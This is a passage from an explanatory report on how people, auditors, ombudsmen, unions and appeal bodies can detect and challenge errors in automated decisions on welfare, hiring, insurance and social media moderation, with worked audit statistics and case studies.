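| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | At least five years from the 2014 cases | Failed until October 2019 | A lawyer, journalists and politicians, then the court |
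| Arkansas formula | 28 months to the ruling | Not needed before the lawsuit | A ruling on public notice |

In Australia and Michigan, agencies corrected errors for people who challenged them but not for anyone else. This saves an agency money, because cancelling one debt costs far less than losing a test case. It can also happen without bad faith, if the official who handles an appeal has no duty to check whether the same error affects others.

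Arkansas is a partial exception to this pattern. Recipients noticed the change at once because they got fewer hours of help, and they reached a court within about a year. In Michigan, by contrast, many people first learned they had been accused when the state took their money. The Dutch case differs from the pattern in another way, because the appeals themselves failed.

Most of the people who exposed these systems could see many cases at once. A legal aid lawyer with ten clients who have all lost hours of care will suspect the formula, while each client may think her own assessment went badly. Auditors could count outcomes, and journalists could find other victims and put pressure on ministers. The Dutch ombudsman identified the injustice early but could not force the authority to act, and the Australian ombudsman did not resolve whether averaging income was legal.

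These lessons apply to machine learning too, because a more complicated model does not remove the main obstacles, which were poor notices, short deadlines and agencies that did not want to learn about errors. A learned model may also be harder to challenge. A lawyer can ask a court to strike down income averaging as a method, but a learned model may misjudge each of the lawyer's clients for a different reason.

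### What would make such systems contestable?

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations for American government systems, written after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. The recommendations cover simple software as well as AI, and they include tools that only advise an official. The reasoning is similar to that in *SCHUFA*: if an official has to follow a score, the score in effect determines the decision.

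Several of the recommendations address what went wrong in these four cases:

- Agencies should announce a system before adopting it, and tell each person that software played a part and what she must show to contest the result.
- People who will be subject to the system, and lawyers who handle challenges, should take part from the start. Former claimants could have told Michigan that they no longer checked their online accounts.
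- Agencies should test the appeal process on realistic cases before launch, and make it usable by people with little money, education or English.
- Software must not replace the legal test. If the law asks whether someone meant to deceive, an unanswered questionnaire cannot settle the matter.
- Agencies must keep records that let them reproduce a decision, and contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrets.
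- Designers should consider not automating at all, and agencies should be able to abandon a system that people cannot effectively challenge.

The rest mostly concern either expertise, including training for the judges who hear appeals, or conditions that the federal government should impose on states that run its programs.

Landau and colleagues also advise agencies to track how many people challenge decisions, since a high rate may reveal a flaw. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. But a low rate should not reassure agencies, since 93 percent of Michigan's fraud cases went unappealed. In their 17 recommendations, Landau and colleagues do not specifically ask agencies to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions. In Michigan, a sample of 20 computer-only findings would have contained about 17 that the state later reversed.

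White House guidance from March 2024, quoted in *Contestability* (Bellovin), told federal agencies to offer "timely human consideration and potential remedy" to people harmed by AI, where practicable. In April 2025, the next administration replaced it with guidance that keeps human review and appeals for high-impact uses but drops the separate duty to notify people harmed by a decision. Both versions govern federal agencies' own systems, so neither would have covered the state systems in Michigan and Arkansas.

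Australia accepted nearly all of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, so an agency can no longer keep losing on the same point without the public being able to see it. The commission also wanted agencies to let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. In November 2024, the government began consulting on a general law for automated decisions.

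Amsterdam's experience shows how much outsiders can learn when a government lets them examine its model. The city built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* access to it. They published their findings in June 2025. An early version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned it, as a council representing welfare recipients had urged before the trial. A wrongly flagged applicant would have known only that the city was investigating her.

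## Who else can check on behalf of affected people?

Amsterdam found its model's bias by comparing many applicants, which no applicant could have done alone. Regulators, auditors, unions and ombudsmen can make such comparisons on other people's behalf, and software can now help a person argue her own case.

| Who checks | What they can see | Errors they can find | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
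| Regulator drawing random files | Any decision, including unappealed ones | Wrong decisions, and how common they are | Corrections or fines, if the law allows |
| Bias auditor | Results for each group | Unequal results for the groups the law names | Nothing |
| Reader of a public register | What the deployer publishes | Systems used without proper checks | Nothing |
| Union or class-action lawyer | The files of many people | Patterns across those people | Nothing, but they can ask a court |
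| Ombudsman | The deployer's file on a complainant | Unfair treatment and ignored evidence | Usually only recommendations |
| Independent appeal body | The file, if the deployer sends it | Wrong decisions that someone appeals | A new decision, binding in some systems |
| Patient with an AI drafting tool | Her own letters and records | Missing documents and misapplied rules | Nothing |

### Drawing files at random

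Appeals are a poor measure of how many insurance denials are wrong, because nobody reviews the denials that patients accept. A regulator could estimate the number by taking a random sample of unappealed denials and asking independent doctors to decide each case afresh. The sample wouldn't depend on which patients were well enough to appeal or which doctors had time to write letters.

Suppose the regulator draws 400 files and the doctors find that 40 of the denials, or 10 percent, were wrong. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the estimated error rate is 10 percent, give or take about 3 points. A sample of 400 gives almost the same margin for an insurer with 50,000 denials as for the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in Medicare Advantage in 2024. The appeal figures for that program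 left the share of wrong denials anywhere between 9 and 98 percent.

The margin of error is much wider for small groups. If 40 of the 400 patients speak little English and four of their denials were wrong, their error rate is also 10 percent, plus or minus about 9 points. To learn whether these patients fare worse than others, the regulator would have to draw extra files from their group.

Deciding who should judge the files is harder. When Fox and colleagues changed how strictly their AI reviewers judged the same clinical notes, the share marked as having an error went from 28 to 97 percent. Doctors may also disagree about whether care was necessary. The 3-point margin does not account for such disagreement. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the wrong denials but also mark 5 percent of the right ones as wrong, they will report an error rate of about 13.5 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.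 Drawing more files will not bring their estimate closer to the true rate.

The regulator can reduce this problem by writing down the standard in advance and having two doctors judge each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements. It can also mix in approved requests and hide the insurer's decisions, so that the doctors can't tell which requests were denied. If each doctor spends 45 minutes on a file and charges $150 an hour, two reviews of 400 files cost $90,000. That is a small expense for an insurer that decides millions of requests, but a large one for a school that checks a few hundred essays for cheating.

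Some of this checking might be automated. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) suggests that a model able to predict whether an appeal deserves to succeed could help regulators audit insurers. A regulator could use such a model to find suspicious files but would still need a random sample of files to measure the error rate.

Random audits have two other weaknesses. The doctors see only what is in the file, so if an AI scribe left out a failed course of physiotherapy, they may wrongly agree with the denial. Auditors could catch some of these errors by calling the patients. An audit also corrects very few decisions by itself. If the insurer in the example has 100,000 unappealed denials, about 10,000 are wrong, and the audit has identified 40 of them. The other patients gain nothing unless the regulator makes the insurer re-examine its decisions, as Michigan's agency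 eventually re-examined its fraud findings.

### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires a different kind of audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that the bias audit must be no more than a year old and that information about it must be public. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result may keep using the tool.

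Few employers published audit results or notices. Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* could find results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) later checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might believe its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and a job applicant cannot tell which.

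The state comptroller's audit found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

Better enforcement would still leave most errors undetected. The audits cover only race and sex, so they would not have revealed that iTutorGroup's software was rejecting older applicants. They also don't measure whether a tool chooses the right people. A program that ranked applicants at random would have nearly perfect impact ratios. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app made that mistake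 equally often for men and women of every race, a bias audit would miss it.

### What a public register leaves out

People can't check a system unless they know it exists. Some governments therefore publish registers of the algorithms they use, but these depend on officials being honest and thorough. New York City's list relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

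The Netherlands has a national register, and some cities keep their own. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's entry on Avola to find out how much outsiders can learn from a register. Avola applies the legal rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies. The eight participants were four city employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society groups. Six of them mapped who controls the system and who can complain to whom. The study team used these maps to work out how a wrong refusal might go uncorrected.

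In their scenario, Avola receives out-of-date information about an applicant and recommends refusing her. The caseworker has the final say but trusts the program, because it supposedly just implements the law. The caseworker may also be short of time, and may have to explain herself to quality assurance staff if she departs from the recommendation. The applicant complains, and the city passes it to her caseworker. If the city handles every complaint separately, nobody notices that other people have the same problem, and the developer never hears about it.

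The applicant then goes to the ombudsman, who asks how the city tested Avola. The city's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them. A civil society group considering a lawsuit can learn even less, because the register discloses only that the city carried out the assessment. With the city's help, de Troya and colleagues read the assessment itself. It should have given an error rate, but officials had written instead that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

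This sequence of failures is a model; the researchers did not observe it, and the participants included no caseworkers or welfare applicants. However, the city did not in fact track the error rate, so no outsider could have obtained it from the register or through a freedom of information request.

An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". That criticism of this entry is fair, but registers may still be useful inside government, since officials who have to list their systems must find out what they are running and what the risks are. De Troya and colleagues also recognise that cities lack staff and expertise, and recommend designing registers for ombudsmen, journalists and researchers as well as the general public. Publishing the full assessment and the result of a random audit would give those readers something to check.

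### Unions, ombudsmen and advocates

A union can find patterns by combining files that its members obtained separately. In cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the companies in April 2023 to tell drivers more about automated decisions. It also found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers had been little more than symbolic.

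Suppose Uber's software closes a driver's account for suspected fraud. Her file shows her trips and the date of the closure, and nothing in it looks wrong. If her union collects the files of 300 drivers in the same position, it may notice that 200 of them had just bought a new phone. She could then argue that the software mistakes new phones for stolen accounts. The union still couldn't calculate how often the software is wrong, because drivers who did commit fraud are unlikely to send in their files. The EU's planned limits on "abusive" access requests could also make it harder to collect the files, since the union would be using them for a dispute.

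Lawyers in a class action can demand documents that people could not get through an access request, such as UnitedHealth's internal policies on nursing home stays. But they need a claim that the law recognises, and the case may take years.

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public services for free and can act on unfairness that isn't illegal. In 2024–25, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2025) received 3,231 complaints about adult social care in England, investigated 907 and upheld 776. Compliance with its recommendations was 99 percent, though it cannot enforce them. Like the insurers' overturn rate, the upheld share of 86 percent is not an error rate, because the ombudsman investigates a minority of complaints. In the same year, 9,692 complaints to the national health ombudsman required an investigation. According to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's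 *Media FAQ*, it upheld 545, or 75 percent, of the complaints that needed a detailed investigation, which implies only about 730 such investigations.

Probably few of these complaints concerned AI, and ombudsmen may not be the right people to examine a model. Those in the Avola study were more interested in how a decision affects someone than in how the program works, so they are good at spotting evidence that an official ignored. They would probably need technical help to discover that a model misjudges a whole group.

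Advocates can also help people get the right documents. *Claim File Helper*, a free tool from the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, writes a letter asking a health insurer for everything it used to deny a claim. The file may include case notes, internal messages and recordings of phone calls. Some patients won their appeals after a recording showed that the insurer's staff had introduced an error into their case, which would have been very hard to prove from the denial letter.

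### Independent appeals against social media platforms

People who dispute a decision need someone other than the deployer to rule on it. The EU provides for this on social media, where software makes many of the decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body free of charge. Nine such bodies exist in eight countries, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

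According to its own *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
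| Found for the user because the platform had not supplied the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59 percent of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions would misleadingly raise the figure to 88 percent, because most defaults concerned suspended accounts, and the Centre overturned only 35 percent of suspensions when it could see the content behind them. It overturned 52 percent of decisions to remove posts and 63 percent of decisions to leave them up.

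Platforms have little reason to cooperate, because the Centre's decisions do not bind them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. According to Black Belt News Network, YouTube earlier argued that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. The two have since signed an agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content.

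A rule that the user wins if the company withholds the file is good for users who cannot get the file themselves. Stewart proposes a similar presumption against employers that fail to keep the model they used. But the presumption has to have consequences for the company. If Meta had to restore an account after every default, it would probably find more of the missing posts.

The Centre has helped some users. TikTok lifted a penalty against a Romanian user after the Centre found that their post was not hate speech. Organisations have also used the Centre to look for patterns. The Slovak group digiQ submitted hateful posts in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or never assessed, and the Centre overturned 84 percent of the decisions it reviewed. This points to a weakness in how platforms moderate smaller languages, but the figure is not an error rate for Slovak because digiQ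 chose the posts.

The Centre applies each platform's own rules, so it can tell a user that Facebook misapplied its nudity policy but not that the policy is wrong. Its independence is also open to question, because it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. The results show no obvious favour to Meta, since when a platform had left a post up, the Centre overturned that decision more often for Instagram than for TikTok or YouTube.

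Most disputes never reach this stage. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions directly with the platforms in the Act's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30 percent of them. That leaves some 115 million failed appeals, or about 4,800 for every dispute the Centre received in its reporting year.

### Software that writes the appeal

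An AI tool can read a denial letter, compare it with the insurance policy and the patient's records, and draft an appeal within minutes. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) lists several such tools, including Fight Health Insurance, which is free, and Claimable, which costs about $40 an appeal. Another free service, Counterforce Health, sends copies of appeals to state regulators to alert them to patterns of denials, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. The idea is useful because it lets regulators learn from cases that patients would otherwise fight separately.

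The success rates come from the vendors. Claimable's co-founder put its rate at 75 percent in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* and at over 85 percent, from hundreds of appeals, in IBTimes UK's *Claimable*. Unell puts the general success rate of appeals at about 35 percent for ACA marketplace plans and over 80 percent for Medicare Advantage. Claimable's 75 percent could therefore be about twice the usual rate or slightly below it, depending on which plans its customers have. The company also covers only certain conditions and drugs, which may be the ones where appeals tend to succeed. A coordinator at a North Carolina clinic began getting approvals within a day after switching to Counterforce, but that is one person's experience.

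Independent evidence covers the quality of the letters more than whether they help patients get treatment. For *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), researchers had three commercial models write requests for treatment in 45 physician-validated scenarios. The letters scored above 97 percent on average, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts, but six categories of administrative content needed information from other sources. These were first requests rather than appeals, and no insurer ruled on them. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, conclude that evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce". A trial could settle whether the tool helps by giving it to randomly chosen patients with denials and comparing the share who get treatment with the share in a group without it.

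The tools should help most when a request failed because a document was missing or the insurer misread its own policy. They have no access to an insurer's model or other patients' records. Some tools also predict which appeals will succeed, and Mello and colleagues warn that such predictions can entrench past errors. If an insurer has always rejected appeals for a certain treatment, the tool will advise doctors not to appeal, even if every rejection was wrong.

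An AI-drafted appeal may also contain errors that the patient can't detect. She can check its description of her symptoms, but not whether the medical study or court ruling it cites exists. Even professionals miss such errors. In a $21 million dispute, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. That was one of at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). An invented citation could lead a reviewer to distrust a patient's whole appeal, including the parts that are right.

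### Can appeal systems cope?

Complaints and claims are rising sharply in Britain. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, up 33 percent (Ombudsman, *What are people complaining about?*). Claims against employers rose 39 percent in a year, and judges partly blamed AI (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*). In the first half of 2026, people filed 2,630 applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. At that pace, the full-year total would be 5,260, or 44 percent more than in 2025 (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026, *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*).

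The judge in charge of that court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims, but Guy and Tomlinson are more cautious because caseloads rise and fall for many reasons. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that employment judges also describe their evidence about AI as anecdotal. Ombudsman officials told a UK Parliament committee that they can see the effect of AI tools in their casework. Whether AI-assisted complaints are worse than others is also unclear. Rosenbaum notes in *Generative complaints* that raw numbers don't show whether AI makes a complaint more or less likely to succeed.

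Extra appeals from people who would otherwise have accepted a wrong decision are useful only if someone has time to read them. Suppose an appeal body can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 1,000, of which 400 deserve to succeed. AI then doubles appeals to 2,000, of which 600 deserve to succeed. If the staff still decide 1,000, in the order they arrive, they will correct about 300 errors instead of 400. In October 2026 a Canadian appeal judge, Susan Griffin, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

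Organisations are responding with their own AI. About 40 schools in England use an AI-assisted platform to manage complaints, Local Government Lawyer reports. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva cites a 2025 survey in which 71 percent of American health insurers said they used AI to help decide whether care was necessary. She expects an "AI arms race" in which insurers respond to better appeals with better software. Claimable's co-founder replies that insurers started it and that patients should not have to go without AI tools.

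He has a point, but patients gain little if one program writes an appeal and another summarises it for a doctor who reads only the summary. Mello and colleagues would require insurers to attest that a medical professional has assessed each complex request without an AI-written summary or recommendation. They accept that this would take longer. An appeal body could also use a short form to ask for the missing document or disputed fact, since a ten-page letter now takes almost no effort to produce but still takes time to read.

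### Matching the verifier to the error

The best verifier depends on what went wrong, and the person who can spot an error often needs someone else to get it corrected.

| Kind of error | Who is best placed to find it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about a person | The affected person | Her file, preferably before the decision |
| A fact missing from a record | The affected person, or an auditor | The record and, for an auditor, the original recording |
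| A missing document or misapplied policy | The patient's doctor or an advocate, perhaps with an AI tool | The reasons for the denial and the policy |
| A wrong inference about one person | An independent reviewer | The file, similar cases and the model's results |
| The same wrong inference about many people | A union, legal aid lawyer or ombudsman | Files from many people |
| Unequal treatment of a group | A bias auditor or regulator | Results by group, including age and disability |
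| Wrong decisions that nobody appeals | An auditor drawing files at random | Access to every decision and reviewers independent of the deployer |
| A poor choice of what to predict | Researchers or a regulator | Data on what later happened to people |
| A wrong rule | Courts, legislators and the people the rule affects | The published rule and figures on whom it harms |
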